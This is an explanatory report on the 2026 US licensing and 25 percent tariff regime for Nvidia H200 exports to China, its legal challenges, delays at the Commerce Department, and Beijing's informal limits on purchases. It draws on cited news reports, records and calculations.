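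Most H200s that Americans buy are exempt from the 25 percent charge. Trump exempted chips for US data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and let the Commerce Secretary add other uses. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, quotes a Washington Post explanation that the two chips will be taxed only if they are going to customers in other countries.

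U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance to importers, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, defines a US data center as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. An American company that put H200s in a smaller facility would have to qualify for another exemption or pay the tariff. The number of such companies is unclear, but they matter for whether the tariff is legal.

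Importers that re-export goods can often reclaim the duty they paid, a refund known as drawback. Trump barred drawback for this tariff. Otherwise Nvidia could have paid the 25 percent when the chips arrived and recovered most of it when they left for China.

The export rule appears to prevent companies from avoiding the tariff by testing the chips in a foreign trade zone. These zones are sites inside the United States that customs law treats as outside its customs territory, so companies can store goods there and send them abroad without paying duty. But BIS requires the lab to test the chips in "the customs territory of the United States."

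### What the charge costs Nvidia

Nvidia's own figures show roughly how much the tariff can have raised. In the three months to July 26, 2026, the first quarter in which it shipped H200s under the licenses, Nvidia had data center revenue of $89.0 billion. Shipments of Hopper chips to China made up less than 1 percent of that:

$89.0 billion × 1 percent = $890 million

$890 million × 25 percent ≈ $223 million

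So the government collected less than about $223 million on that quarter's shipments, assuming the value declared to customs was no higher than the price customers paid. The declared value can be lower than the sale price, for instance if one part of a company imports the goods and another resells them. The government's share of the sale would then be below 25 percent.

Nvidia says it has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and does not expect to. On a $100 sale with the same declared value, it therefore pays the government $25 and keeps $75 before its other costs. To keep $100, it would have to charge about $133, because the tariff would rise with the price.

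The 25 percent tariff probably did not make the sales unprofitable. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 75 percent that quarter, so $100 of sales cost it $25 on average. If the H200 earned the same margin, Nvidia would still have $50 left after the tariff. But the tariff gave Nvidia less reason to set aside production for China when other customers wanted the same factory capacity and paid no tariff.

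### The H20 arrangement and the two legal bans

The government had tried a more direct method in August 2025, when it asked for 15 percent of the revenue from the H20 and its AMD counterpart. Dong quotes Trump as saying that he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something." According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, one Wall Street firm expected the arrangement to bring in about $2 billion. Nvidia's sales under the H20 licenses came to about $60 million, and 15 percent of that would have been about $9 million.

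Such a payment conflicts with two legal bans. The Export Clause of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Cato Institute, in *Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax*, judged the 15 percent arrangement likely unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it in court soon.

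An import tariff looks like a way around both bans. It taxes goods coming in, and customs officers collect it under a different law from the one that governs licenses. Heise's *AI Chips for China*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, presents the constitutional ban as the reason for the arrangement, which the magazine *Reason* calls a workaround. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients in *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) that the tariff gives the government a way to "obtain a cut of permitted sales."

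The White House gives different official reasons for the tariff, saying it will encourage domestic production and reduce reliance on foreign supply chains. Trump has been more direct, saying the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value," according to Dong.

### Whether the tariff law allows the charge

Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that those imports threaten to impair national security. Lutnick sent Trump his findings on semiconductors on December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the 25 percent charge. As of late March 2026, the government did not appear to have published those findings, according to the Congressional Research Service.

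Dong argues that the charge has nothing to do with adjusting imports. H200s bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires it, and they leave after testing. Taxing them does not make Americans less dependent on foreign chips. The Congressional Research Service raises the same objection, writing that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" when the law authorizes the reverse.

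The choice of chips supports this objection. Trump applied the duty to the two chips that BIS named in its new China policy. It does not apply to Blackwells or the older H100. American companies were buying Blackwells in huge numbers, so those would have been the obvious chips to tax if the government wanted to discourage imports of AI chips.

Defenders of the charge can cite some precedent. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 allows the president to charge license fees on imports as well as to limit their quantity. In February 2026, when the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency powers law does not authorize tariffs, it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does. These decisions establish that the president can use Section 232 to raise money from imports, but they leave open whether he can use it on goods that the government itself has required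 a company to import.

The Congressional Research Service suggests two further replies. A company could avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States, which fits the goal of more domestic production. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on tariffs, although they may be less inclined to do so since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

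### Whether it is a license fee or an export tax

Dong is most confident in the argument based on the ban on license fees. Dong argues that the government has only moved the place of payment from BIS to customs, and that exporters must still pay the duty to get a license. The argument depends largely on how broadly a court would read the phrase "in connection with" in the ban. A broad reading could cover a charge under another law if its purpose is to make exporters pay for licenses. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

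The government's best reply is that the tariff and the licenses do not cover exactly the same chips. An American company with a small data center might pay the tariff without exporting anything, and an exporter would not pay it on a chip made in the United States. The H100 would be another example if BIS licensed it for China. But these are marginal cases, and a judge might give more weight to what happens to almost every H200 on which importers pay the duty.

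The Export Clause also raises the question of how far a court should look past what a charge is called. The Supreme Court has interpreted the clause to forbid taxes on exported goods and taxes that directly burden the process of exporting. It struck down a tax on bills of lading (the shipping documents that accompany every cargo) and taxes on marine insurance for export shipments. But it upheld a corporate income tax as applied to an exporter, because the tax did not single out exports.

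The H200 tariff is formally a tax on imports, but the chips subject to it are mostly on their way to China and would not otherwise enter the United States. A court that looked at how the tariff works in practice could decide that it taxes goods in the course of export. The government could not easily defend it as a "user fee," a charge for a service, because the amount depends on the value of the chips and not on the cost of reviewing them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration does not appear to have made that argument.

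The new arrangement may even be weaker than the old one under the Export Clause. H20s went to China from Taiwan, so the government could argue that nobody was exporting them "from any State." It gave up that argument when it brought the H200 through the United States to charge an import duty. Dong still says only that the charge "may" violate the Export Clause, but says without qualification that it breaks the ban on license fees.

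Congress could repeal the ban on license fees or amend Section 232 to allow charges of this kind, but it could not authorize a tax that violates the Export Clause.

### Who could challenge it

Nvidia pays the tariff but has little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a loss in court by refusing the licenses. Chinese buyers also have little reason to challenge it. Dong expected them to accept a higher price to get the chips, though Nvidia says they have not paid any of the tariff so far.

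Dong therefore looks to companies that lose something when Nvidia gets a license. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei face a new competitor, American AI companies face Chinese rivals with better hardware, and other customers may wait longer for chips. Each would have to show a concrete injury and connect it to the payment. To make that connection, Dong relies on Trump's statements, which suggest that he would not have allowed the licenses without the money. Dong wrote in January, before Nvidia had delivered anything. Few chips have shipped since then, which makes serious harm to a competitor harder to show.

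California might have a different kind of case. Nvidia has its headquarters there and pays state tax on part of its income, so a federal charge that reduces that income also reduces the state's revenue. This argument works only if Nvidia absorbs the charge, as it says it does, and the sums are small so far.

Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware on January 14, the day Trump signed the proclamation, as Montgomery (2026) reported in *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*. They argued that the law forbids payments for export licenses. But they asked only for company records about the agreements, so a win would leave the 25 percent charge in place.

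## License review inside the US government

The tariff matters only once Nvidia brings chips into the United States for a Chinese buyer, and Nvidia had little reason to do that before BIS approved a license, which first happened in February 2026. Until then, four departments were reviewing Nvidia's applications, and the review stalled for a time over what Nvidia and its customers would have to promise.

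### How an application moves

The review follows Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, and BIS's own regulations. The exporter files online and names the chip, the quantity, the buyer, the other companies involved and the intended use. An application for H200s also includes the certifications that the January rule requires. BIS checks that the application is complete and refers it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy, each of which recommends approval or denial. If a department misses its deadline, BIS can assume the department has no objection.

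If the departments agree, BIS issues the decision. If they disagree, the case can go up through two committees and a cabinet-level board to the president.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration and referral | BIS | 9 days | 9 days |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy, separately | 30 days | 39 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce appointee | 14 days | 53 days |
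| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 days |
| President | The president | 5 days to appeal | 90 days |

The departments have 90 days to resolve an application or send it to the president. The wait can be longer because the 90 days don't include delays the exporter agrees to or time officials spend investigating the buyer.

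Commerce has an advantage in this process because the chair of the Operating Committee can decide without a majority. A department that objects has to appeal, and a Senate-confirmed official has to sign the appeal. For the H200, the final appeal would have gone to Trump, who had already announced the sales. An official at State or Defense who disliked the policy probably had a better chance of tightening the conditions than of stopping a license.

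When BIS grants a license, it can approve fewer chips than the exporter requested, limit who may use them, forbid resale, and require delivery reports or inspections, among other conditions. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal predicted strict terms for the H200 in *BIS Revises Review Policy for H200 AI Chip Exports* (2026), which also quotes White House official Michael Kratsios saying that the United States "isn't opening the floodgates." The firm expected technical review at BIS to determine the outcomes and underestimated how closely senior officials would be involved.

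### The dispute over customer checks

Nvidia applied on December 19 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). This was eleven days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before the new rule took effect.

By early February, Nvidia still had no license. The Financial Times reported that the sales were on hold pending a national security review, and that Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether they could get licenses and on what terms. Reuters, whose summary of the report ran in The Standard as *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, could not immediately verify it. The State Department reportedly wanted tougher safeguards than Commerce did. If so, the dispute was over the conditions of the sales, since Trump had already decided to allow them.

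Reuters reported the same week that Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions, including a "know your customer" requirement meant to keep the chips away from China's military. The January rule already required Nvidia to pass on the buyer's description of its screening procedures. The draft license terms may have required more than that, or Nvidia may have resisted taking responsibility for facts that only the buyer could know.

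At the February 10 Senate hearing, Lutnick called the license terms "very detailed" and said that Nvidia "must live with" them. He also said Commerce had worked them out with State. If so, the two departments had settled their differences by then, and only Nvidia had yet to accept the terms.

When a senator asked if he trusted the Chinese to obey the restrictions, he deferred to Trump, BNN Bloomberg reported. He said that the president and the secretary of state were in charge of the relationship with China, and that "we follow their lead." He also brought up China's use of rare earths and magnets as leverage, which suggests that the H200 terms were part of a wider negotiation.

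Nvidia announced its first license, for small amounts of H200s, on February 25, fifteen days after the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Nvidia did not name the customers. It is unclear whether Nvidia accepted the customer checks as drafted or the government softened them.

The first license seems to have come fairly quickly after the new rule took effect, given that the product was newly allowed, the destination was China and two departments were reportedly at odds. Nvidia announced the license 41 days after the rule took effect and 68 days after applying for the Tencent sale. The average for all BIS applications in fiscal year 2023 was 38 days.

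### The evidence of a bottleneck

The main evidence that BIS was holding up exports is a Bloomberg investigation published on April 10, twelve days before Lutnick's second hearing. Bloomberg Government ran it as *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), and TTNews syndicated it as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It is based on interviews with more than 20 people, all anonymous.

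Several of those people said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every license. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, many of them routine, and his predecessors rarely commented on individual applications. The regulations give the under secretary a defined role only when an exporter appeals a decision. Kessler had a computer system that let him block any license, and when companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him to get a license approved. According to several sources, Lutnick also often demanded the final say and had delayed chip licenses.

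BIS had also lost many of the people who review license applications. Its headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in its licensing and rulemaking unit, the Export Administration, had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. The unit had no permanent head. BIS received a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal year 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

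Commerce spokespeople declined to comment. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended what he called a "nimble and hands-on approach" and said that the days of rubber-stamping decisions were over. An unnamed person familiar with BIS operations denied that there was a licensing backlog, called the account of Lutnick's involvement false, and said that the bureau aimed to add 100 staff by July.

The same person offered two reasons why BIS had processed about 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025. Applications had fallen by 15 percent, and the government had shut down for 43 days. Together these could explain almost the whole decline:

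0.85 × (1 − 43/365) ≈ 0.75

This calculation is generous. The shutdown may have reduced the number of applications, in which case the calculation counts it twice, and BIS could have caught up afterward. According to another source, BIS also suspended processing for a time in early 2025, which the defense omits. Still, the drop in output alone is weak evidence of a bottleneck.

The processing times are stronger evidence, though they cover different groups of exports. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, found that license reviews for its members' chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The 38-day average for 2023 covers exports of all kinds. The first half of 2025 also partly overlaps with the reported suspension. Neither figure measures how long BIS took to review H200 applications.

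Nvidia had faced similar delays with the H20 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* described a backlog that was reportedly the worst in 30 years, and complaints from staff that Kessler had urged them to limit direct contact with companies.

It seems doubtful that delays at BIS were the reason Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* concluded from the Bloomberg investigation that they "now appear to be the reason", but Bloomberg did not report that. The H200 applications were few and already had senior officials' attention, so a shortage of licensing officers would probably have slowed routine exports more. The loss of the semiconductor licensing director could have mattered, as could the war in Iran, which had occupied top officials since late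 February.

Kessler's personal control may sometimes have helped Nvidia. In November 2026, three people told The Information that he had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, and two of them said he sometimes did so over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). The report dates this only to "recent months," so it may not describe what happened before April. This report and Bloomberg's account could both be true, since an official who can block any license can also speed one up. Overruling another department would not necessarily break the rules, because Commerce's decision stands unless the department appeals.

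### Who received licenses, and for how many chips

License applications are normally confidential, but Commerce must give them to the leaders of the responsible congressional committees if they ask. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, used that power to demand information from Kessler about the chip sales, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from Meeks's office.

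Detailed figures first became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The records cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 11, 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent, across 21 applications.

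The table, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), lists the largest published approvals and the smaller ones for Baidu and the carmaker BYD. It combines parent companies with their subsidiaries.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None reported |
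| Baidu | 43,000 | None reported |
| BYD | 4,000 | None reported |
| DiDi | None reported | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None reported | 75,000 |

These add up to 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for other buyers, probably including the retailer JD.com and distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, which relays a May 14 Reuters report, lists all three among roughly ten companies cleared to buy up to 75,000 H200s each.

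Some later coverage gives a higher limit. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips. BIS may have raised the limit after May, since *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that licensing had extended to more buyers by mid-July. For the period up to May, 75,000 is the better figure because it comes from BIS's own records. Headlines that gave Tencent 150,000 chips counted Nvidia's and AMD's together.

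Nvidia got permission to sell Tencent about a sixth of the 445,000 chips it had requested. Still, the approvals in the table alone cover 272,000 Nvidia chips, more than five times the number of H200s in xAI's Colossus in June 2025. Published accounts of the records do not date each approval, so it is unclear how many of these licenses existed when Lutnick testified on April 22. Huang said in March that Nvidia had licenses for many customers, which suggests that BIS had already gone well beyond the first license.

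The records also support Lutnick's statement that there had been no sales. On May 11, nineteen days after the hearing, BIS still listed the approved licenses for both Nvidia and AMD as "Approved, not shipped."

### Whether the review was thorough

The review was slow, but after Mast released the records, members of both parties said it had also been careless. Meeks said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny," according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee found that the risk of diversion was rated low in every Nvidia and AMD application. Mast said that Nvidia's applications named two fake companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he suspected were fronts for smuggling.

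The New York Times had already looked into New Matrix. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), Commerce had cleared the Beijing company to assemble H200 servers, although its office was empty and it had ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted firm. If that is right, officials either missed the empty office, which a visit might have revealed, or accepted it.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, objected that over 30 percent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the 2026 list, and their approvals make up 31 percent of the total. But the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, so officials could not have relied on the listing in those cases.

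Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS said its decisions involve consultation among several agencies. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one in four and did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly."

That ratio, though, is based on the number of chips, not the number of buyers or applications. BIS approved exactly 75,000 chips for each of several very different companies, which looks more like a standard cap than a judgment about each one. A cap limits how much computing power China gains, but it does not show that officials looked closely at who would receive the chips.

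### How much of the delay the review explains

Lutnick's April testimony came 135 days after Trump announced the sales. The new rule took effect 38 days after the announcement, and Nvidia then went up to 41 more days without a license. US government procedures therefore account for as many as 79 days, nearly three fifths of the total, although Nvidia's resistance to the terms may have lengthened the process.

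For part of this time, Beijing was arguably further along than Washington in approving sales. In January it gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*. The conditions were still under discussion, and one source said they were too restrictive for companies to place orders. A buyer that accepted them still could not have received a chip, because the United States had not yet licensed any. Lutnick did not mention this when he blamed Beijing in April.

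The review explains much less of the delay during the 56 days between Nvidia's announcement of its first license and the hearing. Nvidia could legally ship at least a small number of chips during that period, but it shipped none. Later events also suggest that the main obstacle was no longer in Washington. BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips by May 11 with no recorded shipments, and Kessler still described exports as minimal in mid-July. If slow licensing had been the main problem, deliveries should have risen sharply after BIS granted the licenses.

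American decisions could still have contributed to the lack of sales after February. Buyers may have been unwilling to accept the license conditions, and the late start gave Nvidia less time to arrange production and the required testing. These effects could plausibly have kept deliveries low through April 22, but they are not enough to explain why there were none.

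## Beijing's limits on buying the H200

Chinese officials have limited purchases of the H200 without publishing a ban. They have instructed customs agents, warned companies in meetings and decided on orders one at a time. They have done nearly all of this in private, and most of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

### How China restricts a chip without banning it

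The customs instruction applies at the border. Importers use agents to file their paperwork, and an agent who has heard from customs that a chip may not enter the country is unlikely to file for it, whatever the buyer and Nvidia have agreed. The warnings discourage companies from ordering at all. A company that still wants the chips needs import approval, which the NDRC decides case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

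In January 2026, a person briefed on Chinese officials' instructions on the H200 called their wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now" but added that this might change, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered H200s that companies had already ordered or only new orders.

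One public document suggests that owning the chip is legal. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement result dated October 21, 2026, listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (a little over $60,000) each. A university would be unlikely to publish an illegal purchase, although the listing does not show how the cards entered the country.

The table gives the main steps and the evidence for each.

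| Date | Reported step | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 31, 2025 | The internet regulator summons Nvidia over the H20 | Official Chinese statement |
| August and September 2025 | Officials steer companies away from the H20, then tell them to stop buying Nvidia products | Press reports; Huang later says Nvidia's market share in China is zero |
| Mid-January 2026 | Customs blocks the H200, and officials tell companies to buy it only when necessary | Unnamed sources |
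| Late January 2026 | Four companies receive conditional approval | Unnamed sources; Huang says Nvidia has not heard of it |
| April 22, 2026 | Companies still lack permission to buy | Lutnick's testimony, which fits Nvidia's May filing |
| July 2026 | Officials tell selected companies that they may buy limited numbers for training | Unnamed sources |
| August 2026 | Regulators direct most of the licensed chips to Hong Kong | Unnamed sources |

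Only the July 2025 summons is backed by a public Chinese statement. The NDRC and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about the H200 in January or November. The anonymous accounts that Beijing restricted purchases are still fairly credible, because several news organizations reported restrictions and Nvidia's filings confirm that it shipped no H200s to China through late April. The accounts are weaker evidence for the exact terms, on which the reports sometimes differ.

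### The H20 as a trial run

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia in the same month that Washington moved to allow H20 sales again. In its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that "serious security issues" with Nvidia's chips had come to light. It noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip.

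The lawmakers' proposals are weak evidence for a backdoor because they suggest the chips lacked the tracking features the lawmakers wanted to require. The claim about remote shutdown would be much more serious if true, but the statement attributed it to unnamed experts. Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

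Geopolitechs also notes that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. The H20 therefore remained legal to buy, but Chinese companies now knew that the regulator distrusted it. The state news agency Xinhua covered the summons the same day, in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), and presented it as a way to protect Chinese users' data. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, called the summons normal international practice in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), an article on a Chinese website. The article also said the government had "zero tolerance" for backdoors.

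H20 sales effectively ended around August 2025, according to Reuters. Beijing had thus shut out a chip that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell, without passing a law or announcing a ban.

### The January block

Chinese officials used the same method with the H200 in the week that Washington formally opened the way to its sale. Customs authorities told agents that the chip could not enter China, according to three people briefed on the matter. On January 13, the day BIS issued its rule, officials also called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the H200 "unless necessary."

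The Information reported that Beijing would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as research and development with universities. One of Reuters' sources also said officials were discussing exemptions for universities and research.

MLex, a news service that covers regulation, gives a similar account of the customs block in *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026). It understood that Chinese server makers and technology companies had received a customs notice to halt imports. It reported that China had separately banned some foreign cybersecurity software, which suggests that the H200 block was part of a wider effort to reduce the use of foreign technology.

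### Approval with the terms left open

Two weeks later, officials appeared to change course. Reuters reported on January 28 that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were in a queue. One source said the approvals came during Huang's visit to China that week, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips* reported that DeepSeek had also received approval.

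China's industry and commerce ministries had granted these approvals, but the NDRC was still working out the conditions, according to a Reuters report reposted as *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, sources say*. The companies could buy the chip in principle but did not yet know the terms. Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia had not been told of the approvals and that he believed China was still finalizing the license.

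The most specific report about the conditions concerns domestic chips. Reuters had described a proposal to make companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) described this as already in force, with 70 percent of purchases going to Nvidia and 30 percent to Chinese suppliers. If the ratio applied to the number of chips, companies buying 400,000 H200s would also have had to buy about 171,000 Chinese ones:

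400,000 × 30/70 ≈ 171,000

The ratio would have guaranteed Huawei and its domestic competitors a large order while still letting the internet companies buy the better chip. It is unclear whether Beijing ever enforced it.

By the end of January, both governments had agreed in principle to let ByteDance buy the H200, but neither had given it final terms. The US government had said around January 21 that it would approve a license for sales to the company, but Nvidia had not accepted the customer checks the license would require, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

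### The position on April 22

Washington had begun issuing licenses by the time Lutnick testified, but Beijing does not seem to have followed its January approvals with permission to import the chips. The South China Morning Post later wrote that Beijing had deliberately restricted purchases in the months before July. Nvidia still had no H200 deliveries to report in mid-May, when Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* covered the American clearances.

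The January approvals may also explain the orders Huang announced in March. Nvidia's supply was limited and other buyers were waiting, so a company with approval in principle had good reason to order before it had final permission to import the chips. If so, Beijing need not have reversed its position between Huang's announcement and Lutnick's testimony.

### July: Nvidia for training, Chinese chips for inference

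The first clear sign of a looser policy came on July 8, when The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that Beijing might approve small H200 purchases. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that a source told the South China Morning Post much the same about Alibaba, which owns the newspaper. Each company would have to explain why it needed the H200 and could not use a Chinese chip.

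Officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and give priority to Chinese processors for inference, according to a later Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This kept the H200 for the work where Chinese chips were furthest behind, and reserved for domestic suppliers much of the computing needed to serve hundreds of millions of users.

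The rule would be hard to enforce on its own, because an H200 can do both training and inference, and a company can switch it between the two in its own data center. Keeping the number of H200s small would help, because a company with too few for its training would have little reason to use them for inference.

The numbers were small indeed. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, The Information reported, less than half of what Reuters' sources had said three companies could buy in January. The American limits were much looser:

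| Limit | Number of chips |
| --- | --- |
| US cap of 50 percent of American volume, as estimated by a think tank | 900,000 H200-equivalents |
| BIS approvals by May 11 for five large buyers | 272,000 Nvidia chips |
| Beijing's January approvals for three companies | More than 400,000 H200s |
| Beijing's possible total in July | Fewer than 200,000 H200s |

*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the estimate of the US cap from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The table shows that by July, Beijing's limit was lower than the number of Nvidia chips BIS had cleared for just five buyers. That limit would have held down sales even if the US had approved every application.

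### The instruction to use Hong Kong

In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. A few other technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). But Beijing wanted most of each company's US-licensed allowance to stay off the mainland, and regulators were directing buyers toward Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. The Financial Times put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, so 10,000 chips could be as little as a tenth of it.

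Hong Kong is a poor place for the rest because it lacks the electricity to run them, as both Tom's Hardware and The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* point out. An H200 draws up to 700 watts by Nvidia's specifications. One company's remaining 90,000 chips would therefore need about 63 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of each server:

90,000 × 700 watts = 63 megawatts

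Several companies doing this at once would need several times as much power, in a crowded city with little room for data centers.

Chinese regulators presumably knew this. The instruction may have been a real attempt to let companies use American chips without building the mainland's AI industry on them, or a polite way to refuse most purchases while appearing to allow them. What happened next fits a refusal better. In early November, Beijing still had not approved large-scale imports, and Reuters' sources described about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong as waiting to go to the mainland, not as running in Hong Kong. Later that month, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

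### Beijing's reasons

The officials who restricted the H200 in January gave no reasons, according to Reuters' sources, although the Chinese government has publicly explained its objections to the H20. Reuters suggested that Beijing might want to ban the chip to help domestic chipmakers, might still be deciding on restrictions, or might be using the measures as leverage in talks with Washington.

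The best-supported explanation for the limits is that Beijing wants self-reliance in chips. The analysts Feng cites said this remained its focus even as it loosened the rules in July. They described limited H200 purchases as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. The reported conditions closely fit this explanation. A purchase quota guarantees sales for domestic chipmakers, and requiring companies to justify each foreign purchase makes Chinese chips the default. Chipmakers also need large customers to find faults in their products and write software for them, and Huawei would have fewer such customers if every internet company could buy as many H200s as it wanted.

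Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. Since 2022 Nvidia had designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 for China to comply with American rules. Washington later restricted all three, though it allowed the H20 again within months. Chinese planners could reasonably expect Washington to withdraw approval for the H200 too, since Trump's approval did not commit him or a future president to keep issuing licenses.

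The security suspicions are harder to judge. They are the only reason Chinese authorities have given in a formal statement. Yet six months after the summons, Beijing conditionally approved the H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20, for four of the country's most important AI companies. If officials believed that Washington could shut these chips down remotely, approving them was a large risk. They may have considered the risk acceptable for small numbers of chips, or they may have raised the suspicions mainly to discourage buyers. Keeping most of the chips in Hong Kong would limit the damage to the mainland if the suspicions were correct.

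The American conditions could have added to this suspicion. BIS said in a press release, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), that the required tests in the United States would verify the chips' "performance and security." The rule lists only performance measurements, so a Chinese official might well wonder what else the Americans would do to the chips before exporting them.

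The customer checks raise a similar problem, because they would give Washington information about Chinese cloud companies' clients. The internet regulator had cited laws on data security and personal information when it summoned Nvidia.

There is little direct evidence that these terms held up sales. Reuters reported in April that disagreements over the terms in both China and the United States had stalled sales of the chips, but it did not specify which terms the Chinese side disliked. The testing and disclosure rules are a reasonable guess.

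### What the Chinese companies wanted

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek wanted the H200 because they were competing with American companies such as OpenAI and needed more computing power to train their models than Chinese chipmakers could supply. Sources told Reuters in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. Huang's remark in late January that Nvidia had yet to receive orders from the approved companies suggests that this figure included requests that were not firm purchases. Even so, it was at least ten times the total that Beijing was reportedly considering in July.

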